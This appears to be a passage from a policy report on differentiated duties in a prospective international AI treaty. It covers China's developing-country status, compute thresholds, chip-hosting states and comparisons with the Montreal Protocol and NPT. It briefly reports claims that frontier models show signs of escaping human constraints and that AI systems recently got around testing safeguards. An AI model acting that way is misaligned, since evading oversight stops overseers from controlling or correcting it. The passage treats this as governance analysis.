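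Classifying China by income gives yet another result. The World Bank listed China as an upper-middle-income economy for the year to June 2026. The bank's *Who moves up and why?* explains that the next update moved six countries into a higher group, but not China. China therefore remains in the upper-middle-income group, which covered average incomes from $4,636 to $14,375 per person in 2025, according to Our World in Data. The World Bank's groups have no legal force in any of the four regimes. If an AI treaty used them, China would lose its delay when its average income rose above the group's upper limit, regardless of what AI models its companies could train.

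### The 2025 pledge at the WTO

In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new "special and differential treatment" in current or future WTO negotiations. The term covers longer deadlines, lighter commitments and help with compliance. But Vice Commerce Minister Li Chenggang said that China remained a developing country and would continue to stand with the Global South, CGTN (2025) reported.

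The United States had argued that the WTO could not reform meaningfully until China and other large economies gave up special and differential treatment (SDT), according to TVB News' *China says it will no longer seek SDT benefits* (2025). The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called China's announcement that it would no longer seek these benefits "a culmination of many years of hard work" (CCPIT's *China safeguards multilateral trade, advances GDI* (2025)).

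Under the pledge, China keeps the benefits it has under existing agreements. Li announced the change in a speech, without amending any treaty. China probably gave up little, since its terms of entry to the WTO had already denied it many of the usual privileges. The pledge covers only the WTO, so China can still ask for extra time in an AI agreement.

### Strong models and limited chips

Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, which trail the best public American models by about three months on Raschka's measure. Zhou's Chinese essay on AI and world order, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), says Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and came fourth of 189 models in one independent ranking. Zhou adds that leading Chinese models cost much less than comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth as much, and that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing.

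China is much weaker in chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chip output has about one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each one is slower. American export controls also limit its access to the equipment it would need to catch up.

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated how much power the chips could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips the buildings contained. They concluded that the working chips have as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with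 a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

Even so, Horinger is large enough to matter for a treaty. If all of it worked on one training run at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, it would perform:

81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

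The campus would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the lower end of Stauffacher's proposed threshold, in about 36 days, or in 80 days at the bottom of the estimated range. It probably serves many customers, and connecting all its buildings for one run would be difficult. But Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that are probably as large or slightly larger. China is clearly an AI-producing state, whatever its income per person.

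A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost a year at Horinger and about 26 days at Colossus 2. The chip shortage therefore affects how many very large models Chinese companies can train, and how quickly, more than whether they can train one at all.

### What China says it wants

China has presented itself mainly as a provider of AI to poorer countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation's aims as international cooperation, global governance and the safe, fair development of AI, and mentions no limit on frontier models. The organisation also aims to widen access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's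 *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

Most founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization were African or Asian countries, though Russia, Brazil and Cuba also signed (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Togo, signed at the end of July (CCTV News, 2026, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

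Chinese statements on the dangers of AI have also become blunter. On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the problems of global AI governance. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and even threaten human survival, during an "intelligence explosion" in which it rapidly improves itself.

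*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that the essay may express only the journal's view and does not call for AI development to slow down.

Qing Yuan's proposals leave room for both equal and unequal duties. In the essay, Qing Yuan calls for rules that take account of countries' different stages of development, opposes imposing a single regulatory template, and supports safety "red lines" that nobody may cross. An agreement could combine these by letting countries vary in how they license or test AI while holding all of them to the same prohibitions. Qing Yuan does not say whether a limit on large training runs should apply equally to all countries or vary between them, and China's position on that question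 would largely determine whether it asked for a delay.

The essay also criticizes unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. It cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of AI venture capital. These figures support the case for helping most developing countries, but they have little bearing on China, whose companies are among the leading developers. Qing Yuan proposes giving developing countries computing power, training and simple applications, which China can supply.

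When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he urged the two countries to cooperate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). For now, American opposition is at least as large an obstacle to binding limits as any Chinese demand for extra time to comply.

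### Would a delay bring China in?

The ozone treaty offers some support for a delay. China joined with ten extra years to comply, and it closed its last CFC plants two and a half years early. An AI agreement without China would leave out the country closest to the United States in frontier AI, so a delay of a few years might seem reasonable if it persuaded China to join.

China refused to join the ozone treaty when it offered developing countries little more than extra time to comply, and joined after the parties promised money. It would probably want something other than time in an AI agreement too. Its companies are short of chips and its officials object to export controls, so easier access to chips would be worth more to it than a later deadline. The United States would be reluctant to offer that, because the chips would help China train larger models if the agreement collapsed.

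A delay for China would also remove much of the reason for the United States to join. Richer countries' cuts in CFCs helped the ozone layer even while China's factories were growing. But if American companies stopped at an agreed limit on frontier AI while Chinese companies continued, a dangerous model might be delayed by only months, and the United States would have lost its lead.

The US Senate has objected to lighter obligations for developing countries before. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions in the same period. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. In 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment even though it gave China later deadlines, so a delay does not always prevent approval. Even then, senators voted without opposition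 that the United States should propose removing China from the ozone treaty's list of developing countries. They are unlikely to be more generous about AI, which they see as a contest with China.

### Fewer chips and fewer past models

China could argue that it needs time to catch up. Since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which has four times as many people. That is about 30 times as much per person. The gap in CFC use was similar in 1989, when Americans used about 36 times as much per person, and a per-person test let China qualify for a grace period.

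Such a test would be a poor guide to danger, because one company can train a frontier model whatever the country's population. Catching up would also mean doing what the agreement was meant to limit. China's complaint would be fairer if the treaty capped each country's total stock of chips at its present level, since that would make the American advantage permanent. A higher fixed allowance for China would answer this complaint better than a delay, because other parties would know in advance how large China's stock could become. A delay would let it grow without limit until the deadline.

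A common limit on the size of training runs would be less one-sided. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would constrain the owner of Colossus 2, which could reach ten times that amount in a month, more than Huawei, which would need almost a year. The United States could still run more models and carry out more experiments below the limit. It would also keep any models it had trained above the limit before the agreement took effect, so China could reasonably ask for restrictions on their use.

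Past harm gives China a weaker claim to lighter obligations in AI than in climate policy. American companies built most of the early frontier models, but those models have not caused a century of accumulated damage. Most of the risk comes from the models that companies in both countries are building now. Zhou's account of a narrowing gap also makes it harder to present China as a latecomer that bears little responsibility.

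China also has the institutions to comply. Since 2023 it has required companies to register many public generative AI services and assess their security before launch. It might need a few months to adapt these rules to a treaty, but so would the United States, and a short preparation period for every party would cover both.

A delay for China would be especially risky because Chinese companies publish their models' weights. If one of them trained a model above the limit and released it, people in every other party could download it the same day, even though their own companies were not allowed to train such a model.

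### Keeping the title and waiving the benefits

As a compromise modeled on the WTO pledge, China could join an AI agreement as a developing country but pledge to take on every frontier duty on the same date as the United States. It would keep its political ties with the Global South, and American officials could say that the rules bound both countries equally. South Korea made a comparable choice in 2019, when it said it would not seek developing-country treatment in future WTO negotiations.

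China says it has provided and mobilised more than 177 billion yuan (about $24 billion) in climate finance for other developing countries since 2016, but it describes this as voluntary and does not accept a developed country's duty to pay. It could likewise give poorer countries computing power and training under an AI agreement, perhaps through the new organisation in Shanghai, without becoming an official donor.

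At the WTO, China gave up only new developing-country benefits and kept the ones it already had. A similar waiver in a new AI treaty would mean more, because China has no existing AI benefits to keep. The treaty should record the waiver in its text or in a declaration that China could not later withdraw, because a promise in a speech would be too easy to reverse once Chinese companies were ready for a larger training run.

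The waiver would have to cover more than dates. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries' compliance depends on effective funding and technology transfer. If an AI agreement contained the same clause, China could accept every deadline and later argue that American export controls on chips excused it from meeting them. Its waiver would need to exclude that defence for frontier duties, while poorer countries kept it for duties they could not afford.

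Voting rights are harder to separate from developing-country status. Under the ozone treaty, tightening the limits requires majorities of both the developing countries and the others. Under a similar rule in an AI agreement, China could waive its grace period and still vote with the developing countries, where it could try to organise members of its new organisation against stricter limits. Negotiators could avoid this by grouping countries for votes on frontier duties by whether they train frontier models. China would then be grouped with the United States for votes on training limits and with other developing countries for votes on matters such as funding.

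## Different duties for states that produce frontier AI and states that use it

An AI agreement could assign duties, as well as votes, according to whether a country trains frontier models. Nepal and China could then both join as developing countries, but only China would owe the duties of an AI-producing state. Several proposals for AI agreements sort countries by what they do, regardless of their income.

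Chip-hosting states are a useful third class alongside AI-producing and AI-using states. They have data centres large enough to train or run frontier models, even if foreigners own or rent the chips.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States published the strictest plan, a complete draft treaty. No government has adopted it. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and inspect the other members.

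The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10²² FLOP. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement.

The rules on chips apply to much smaller operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Every party would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

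These duties would bind every party, including those with no AI industry. Each party would also need a national agency to stay in touch with AI researchers, punish banned research and contain accidental discoveries. The draft gives poorer states no extra time and no fund to pay for this agency, although the United States and China would cover the coalition's regular budget. Those two countries would also be the only initial members of the coalition's executive council, which could amend the treaty without the other parties voting.

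A country that stayed out would have difficulty getting its own chips, because parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. Parties would also need authorisation to sell non-parties other advanced chips, a category broad enough to include modern phone processors. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes to stop a state from developing superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined.

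A non-party could still rent monitored chips in another country, so a state that owned none would have less reason to join. Scher and colleagues mention the stricter option of barring non-parties from renting chips or using models online. That would put far more pressure on states that use frontier AI, but it would also take away services that pose little danger.

### A binding core with voluntary cooperation around it

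Stauffacher's three-layer plan of July 2026 sets its threshold 100 to 1,000 times higher, at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and adds a test of the model's abilities. He takes this combination from banking, where regulators look at a bank's size and judge how complex, interconnected and hard to replace it is.

The test is harder to apply to AI because a state hosting a huge training run might not know until the end whether the model's abilities bring the state under the binding rules. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by using compute alone, though they would prefer to limit abilities directly.

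In the second, voluntary layer of Stauffacher's plan, countries would share testing methods, use common formats for incident reports and model documentation, and recognise each other's assessments. He expects them to take part because incompatible rules are expensive. In the third layer, governments would keep full control of matters such as deployment, online content, data and industrial policy.

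A state that uses frontier AI would therefore have almost no binding duties to postpone, and Stauffacher proposes giving it access to AI rather than extra time to comply. He wants development banks to fund open models and groups of countries to share regional computing centres, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN, because he believes no low- or middle-income country could pay for a frontier training run alone. That is true of most of them, but not of China, which the World Bank still classes as middle-income.

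Regional centres would also change which duties each state has. If ten African countries paid for a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the country where it was located would become a chip host on behalf of all ten. Stauffacher does not say what a host would have to do.

### Certification as a condition of trade

A third plan relies on trade restrictions. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not individual companies, as meeting minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified countries.

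The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines but cannot ground them. National regulators impose penalties instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it decides that the country's supervision is inadequate.

To be certified, a country would have to license AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the companies that train them, and large data centres. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ FLOP for models and 1,000 chips for data centres as example thresholds, and expected the compute figure to need adjusting. Data-centre operators would account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed AI companies and report customers who trained frontier models. The organisation would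 check that the country had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them.

A small country could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, while its own government kept the power to punish them. Trager and colleagues expect this to be cheaper than setting up a national inspectorate and to get countries into the market sooner. There is a precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit to train officials and help correct a serious safety concern.

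The plan's only delay is "some lead time" before countries would have to write the trade restrictions into their own laws. Otherwise, a country could take as long as it liked to prepare, but it would lose trade until it qualified.

How much trade a using state would lose depends on the wording of the import rule, which Trager and colleagues describe in two ways. One version requires only that the AI behind a product was trained in a certified country. A Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer that used an American model could then export freely even if Bangladesh had no certificate. The other version admits AI products only if every country in their supply chain is certified, which would shut out a Bangladeshi software company. The first version would be fairer to using states while they prepared, and would still penalise a country that let companies train unlicensed models.

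| | Scher and colleagues | Stauffacher | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing state | Ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, submit runs above 10²² for approval, ban some research | Follow binding rules, still to be negotiated, for models above the threshold | License frontier models and the companies that train them |
| Chip-hosting state | Register clusters above 16 H100s and admit inspectors | No separate duty | License large data centres and make them report frontier training |
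| Using state | Accept the same bans, search for unregistered clusters, set up an agency | No binding duty in practice, voluntary testing and reporting | Get certified, with the option of borrowing inspectors |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of chip supplies, possible use of force against dangerous projects | None specified | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| Extra time for poorer states | None | None | None, but all states get some lead time to pass trade laws |

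### The Finland–Norway call

Researchers and a foundation wrote these plans. The closest equivalent from a group of national leaders is the call that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued on 21 September 2026. According to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the call aims to keep the most advanced models under human control. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland cites AI systems that recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

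The call is for UN members to explore an institution that seems most like the organisation Trager and colleagues propose. But promising to explore one does not commit governments to a threshold, a licence or a deadline, so they could support the call without deciding how duties should differ.

Teige (2026) points out in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that the Paris declaration of November, which developers also signed, puts a particular obligation on the people who build frontier models. The signatories mostly wanted other countries' companies to be more careful. Finland, Norway, Iceland, Latvia, Kenya and South Africa all use frontier models trained elsewhere.

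### What a delay is worth to a using state

A delay is worth what a country would otherwise have spent or lost by complying during that time. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a five-year delay is worth about 4.33 times the yearly cost of complying.

Suppose a country would spend $3 million a year on an office to test models and investigate incidents, and would gain $100 million if a company trained a model above the treaty's limit there. The yearly cost of the limit is then $100 million multiplied by the chance that a company would want to train such a model there that year. These figures are invented, but they show how differently the same delay can affect two countries.

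| Duty delayed for five years | Yearly cost avoided | Value of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Running the testing office | $3 million | $13 million |
| Training limit, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a run above it | $100,000 | $430,000 |
| Training limit, with a 1 in 2 chance of a run above it | $50 million | $216 million |

Most states that use frontier AI are like the one in the second row. They would gain almost nothing from a delay on the training limit, so offering one would persuade few of them to join. A delay would be very valuable to the country in the third row, which perhaps has cheap energy and a foreign developer looking for a site. But that country would use it to host the kind of training the treaty was meant to stop. Extra time for the testing office would help both countries and be far less dangerous.

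A government might want the delay anyway because it hopes to train large models later. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million today. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, the same run would cost $37 million in five years and $10 million in ten. A fixed limit would therefore begin to affect many more countries in the 2030s, after a five-year delay had ended. A longer delay would help them only by letting them train dangerous models once they could afford to.

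This argument depends on a high threshold. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, even a using state could run into the limits. If a university adapted an open model of 400 billion weights to a local language, using 5 billion tokens of text, it would need:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

That is just over the level at which American and Chinese inspectors would have to come and approve the run. The university could train a model of 8 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens before reaching that level. A delay would help the university somewhat, but it would still need to adapt models after the delay ended. A standing exemption would suit it better, and the draft lets the coalition's technical body grant exemptions for activities it considers safe.

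There is a better case for allowing extra time to search for hidden chips. A country with no large clusters would still have to confirm that it has none, which could mean checking sales records, electricity use and suspicious buildings. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find but those below 100 may be quite difficult. They suggest an alternative timetable that starts with the largest clusters, with ten days for those above 100,000 chips and then another 30 days for those above 10,000. Negotiators could extend this idea by giving small ministries a year or two to find the smallest clusters.

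The danger of waiting would again depend on the training limit. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would take about ten months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but nearly 80 years to reach 10²⁶. A two-year delay would therefore be safe under Stauffacher's threshold but risky under the stricter draft. Scher and colleagues also warn that any staged timetable gives governments more opportunity to hide chips.

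### When a using state becomes a host

States that use frontier AI can quickly become hosts, since developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months. Some might also reasonably want a data centre so they can keep their essential computing at home. Stauffacher reports that attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in 2026 disrupted banking, transport and other services in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

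Sorting duties by activity partly solves the problem, because nobody has to vote to move a country to another group. If every party accepts the training limit when it joins, the limit already applies when a party opens its first large data centre. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country could keep its developing-country status long after its circumstances had changed.

A new host may have postponed the institutions it now needs. Suppose a country is two years into a five-year delay on inspections when a foreign company installs 50,000 H100s there. The company could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. A register that the government updated every 90 days could miss the whole run, even if the government was honest.

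Requiring approval for shipments would work better than relying on the register alone. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve each transfer. It could hold the chips back until inspectors were ready. Under the certification plan, the country could borrow inspectors from the international organisation straight away. Stauffacher's plan has no comparable safeguard, so delaying inspections would be hardest to justify under that plan.

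A national computing centre with 500 H100s, worth about $16 million at 2025 prices, would make its country a host under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but not under the 1,000-chip example in the certification plan. The centre could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 58 days, which is a reason to cover it under the stricter draft. But it would need almost 16 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and under a limit that high, full host duties would burden a poor country for little benefit. An annual declaration of its chips would probably be enough in that case.

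### States in more than one class

Many states would belong to two classes, and some important ones do not fit neatly into any of the three. Norway uses foreign frontier models but also agreed in November to work more closely with Britain on computing power, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Netherlands, which signed the Finland–Norway call, is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, ASML could not sell these machines, even to another party, without the consent of both the United States and China. Classing the Netherlands only as a using state would leave out its most important duty.

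It makes more sense to attach each duty to an activity, so that a country takes on the duties for every activity it carries out. A country could then get extra time to set up a testing office but have to control its exports of chipmaking machines immediately.

A single training run can also involve several countries. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each of the three governments responsible for stopping its own part of any banned work. Trager and colleagues likewise require the company to hold a licence and the data centre to turn away unlicensed customers. If one regulator is weak, the other still has a chance to stop the run.

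That protection disappears if both governments have a grace period. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented out chips in other Southeast Asian countries. A similar company could register in one country with a grace period and put its chips in another, and neither government would yet be checking what it did. A host that has postponed its own inspections should therefore accept large training customers only from countries that already license them, or let international inspectors check them.

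## The charge that unequal AI rules would make the technological divide permanent

Duties based on activity would treat rich and poor countries alike, but some countries have already trained frontier models and others only hope to. Critics in developing countries suspect that a limit agreed now would make that gap permanent. Whether they are right depends on which countries the rules favour and whether that advantage ever ends.

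### Rules that favour latecomers and rules that favour leaders

The Montreal Protocol gave looser rules to developing countries. Richer countries stopped making CFCs in 1996, while China and India could continue until 2010, so developing countries' share of world production grew. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) instead favored the countries that were already ahead. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because each had exploded one before 1 January 1967, while every other party promised never to acquire them.

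An AI limit could favour the leaders even if it were the same for everyone. Suppose all parties ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but let companies keep their existing models and chips. A company that had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP the month before could keep using and selling it, while its competitors could not train one with as much compute.

| Rule | What the leaders keep | What latecomers may do | When the difference ends |
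|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on CFCs | Only exempted uses after 1996 | Produce until 2010 | 2010 |
| NPT | Nuclear weapons | Use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes | No date |
| Equal limit on training runs | Older, larger models and most of the chips | Train up to the same limit and buy more chips | When newer models match the old ones and others have bought enough chips |
| National chip stocks frozen at present levels | Most of the world's chips | Keep the few they have | No date |

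Better algorithms would gradually reduce the older model's advantage. At the rates of progress given earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could match that model after about two to four years, whereas the NPT gives latecomers no legal way to catch up.

But the better algorithms that help latecomers also weaken the limit as a safety measure. Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit each year. If it fell as fast as algorithms improved, no new model could match the old one, and the old model's owner would have a permanent monopoly. A ban on research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues include in their draft, would have a similar effect if it worked.

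The fairest solution would be to apply the rule to existing models as well. If a model is too dangerous for anyone else to build, its owner should have to retire it or run it only under international supervision. This would be hard to verify, because a company could hide a copy of the weights on a few disks. But without this requirement, an agreement with a falling limit would be much like the NPT, in that those who already had the dangerous technology could keep it while others were barred from building it.

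The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. Other countries could narrow that gap by buying chips, but a freeze on national chip stocks would prevent that. Such a freeze is therefore the AI rule most like the NPT.

### The bargain in the NPT

The countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty received two main promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

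These promises were much vaguer than the duties placed on states without nuclear weapons. Article III requires those states, but not the five weapon states, to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. Article VI sets no deadline, number of warheads or penalty.

India took part in the Geneva negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. Its diplomats argued that a treaty should restrain existing arsenals as well as new ones. In 1998, after India had tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later that year, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". India also had a security motive, since China had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. Still, the objection was accurate, because the treaty permanently divided states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967.

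Progress on disarmament has been mixed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Most of the reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, so Article VI accounts for only part of it. All five states still have nuclear weapons, China is building more, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

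Countries without nuclear weapons also gave up some of their influence. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which the parties had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the weapon states failed to disarm. An AI agreement that needed renewal every few years would leave latecomers with more bargaining power than a permanent one.

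The promise of peaceful technology led to real but modest help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has trained radiotherapy staff, helped breed hardier crops and used sterilised insects to clear tsetse flies from Zanzibar. Its main fund for such work has a target of roughly €90 million a year in voluntary contributions. Only about thirty countries operate nuclear power reactors.

Suppliers had a serious reason to withhold nuclear technology, because India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of the most sensitive equipment, even to countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual conditions, which gave India access to civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons.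 This annoyed countries that had joined the treaty partly to get that access.

Even so, nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never been parties, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many governments accepted an unequal treaty because it made their neighbours less likely to build a bomb. A poor country might likewise accept a limit on AI if it feared other countries' models more than it wanted to train its own.

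### The American chip tiers of 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule meant to sort every country into one of three tiers of access to AI chips. Because it was an American regulation, the countries it classified had no vote on it.

The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, which could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could get almost none. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland.

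A middle-tier country could normally import up to 790 million units of total processing performance by the end of 2027. At about 15,800 units for each Nvidia H100, that was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Governments that signed a security agreement with the United States could double the limit. Approved companies from middle-tier countries could go well beyond it, and orders below about 1,700 H100s did not count towards it. American cloud companies could get general permission to build data centres abroad, provided they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted open-weight models.

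These limits would have had little effect on most poor countries. Even the smaller exemption covered orders worth more than $50 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. The rule mattered most to middle-tier countries with money and large plans, such as the Gulf states and India.

The ranking caused offence well beyond the countries that would have reached their limits. The European Commission complained that it divided the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", and Microsoft warned that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Both companies wanted to sell to middle-tier countries. Anthropic supported the framework and asked for the 1,700-chip exemption to be reduced, because it thought smugglers would abuse it.

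Commercial and diplomatic interests led the Trump administration to announce on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". That week, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

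Washington kept control over access after the withdrawal. The American rule of November 2026 again restricts chip sales to several middle-tier countries, including Brazil and Malaysia. Washington has changed the terms for these countries twice in less than two years without asking their governments, so they have good reason to doubt promises of access that depend on American policy.

### What governments said at the UN in September 2026

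In September 2026, 128 delegations mentioned AI in their statements at the UN, up from five in 2022 (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the West and China. Developing countries often feared being excluded but disagreed about whether to slow AI down.

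Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made the charge most clearly when he told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He argued that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

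Dar did not oppose limits, and he wanted humans to control the speed and nature of future AI capabilities. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports that he also welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely. He objected to a few companies or capitals making the decisions, and wanted them made at the UN. That objection has some history in Pakistan, which stayed outside the NPT and built its own nuclear weapons.

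Nigeria was much less worried about the technology itself. In its address, published by Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), it said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." It compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and blamed much of the anxiety on distrust between people. Later it warned that no country can protect itself completely from dangers beyond its borders, and that cyberattacks exploit gaps between national responses. That would be a good argument for common AI rules, but Nigeria did not apply it to them.

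India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each country's right to develop its own models and warned that misuse of AI could sharpen bias and weaken mutual respect, according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). India does not reject common standards. George (2025), a senior Indian diplomat, told the Security Council in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* that AI needed governance that addressed risks and made its benefits accessible to all. India's position is compatible with a high limit on training, but perhaps not with a low one.

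The Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted a larger role in the AI industry. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards that others had written. Its prime minister supported a UN fund for AI capacity and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, which comes mostly from Congolese mines. South Africa made a similar connection, so both governments seem to see minerals as bargaining power.

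Barbados wanted more regulation than most. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, called for rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". In November she co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with the UN. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she agreed, when asked, that a frontier company should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off the company's models in an emergency.

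Argentina took almost the opposite view. President Javier Milei argued that government control of AI innovation let some people limit what everyone else could create. He promised not to regulate in advance and offered limited liability for companies operating AI agents, along with tax incentives. In October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine energy company had already signed a letter of intent for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts. At that size it could power more than 300,000 H100s, so Argentina is a plausible host for companies trying to avoid a treaty.

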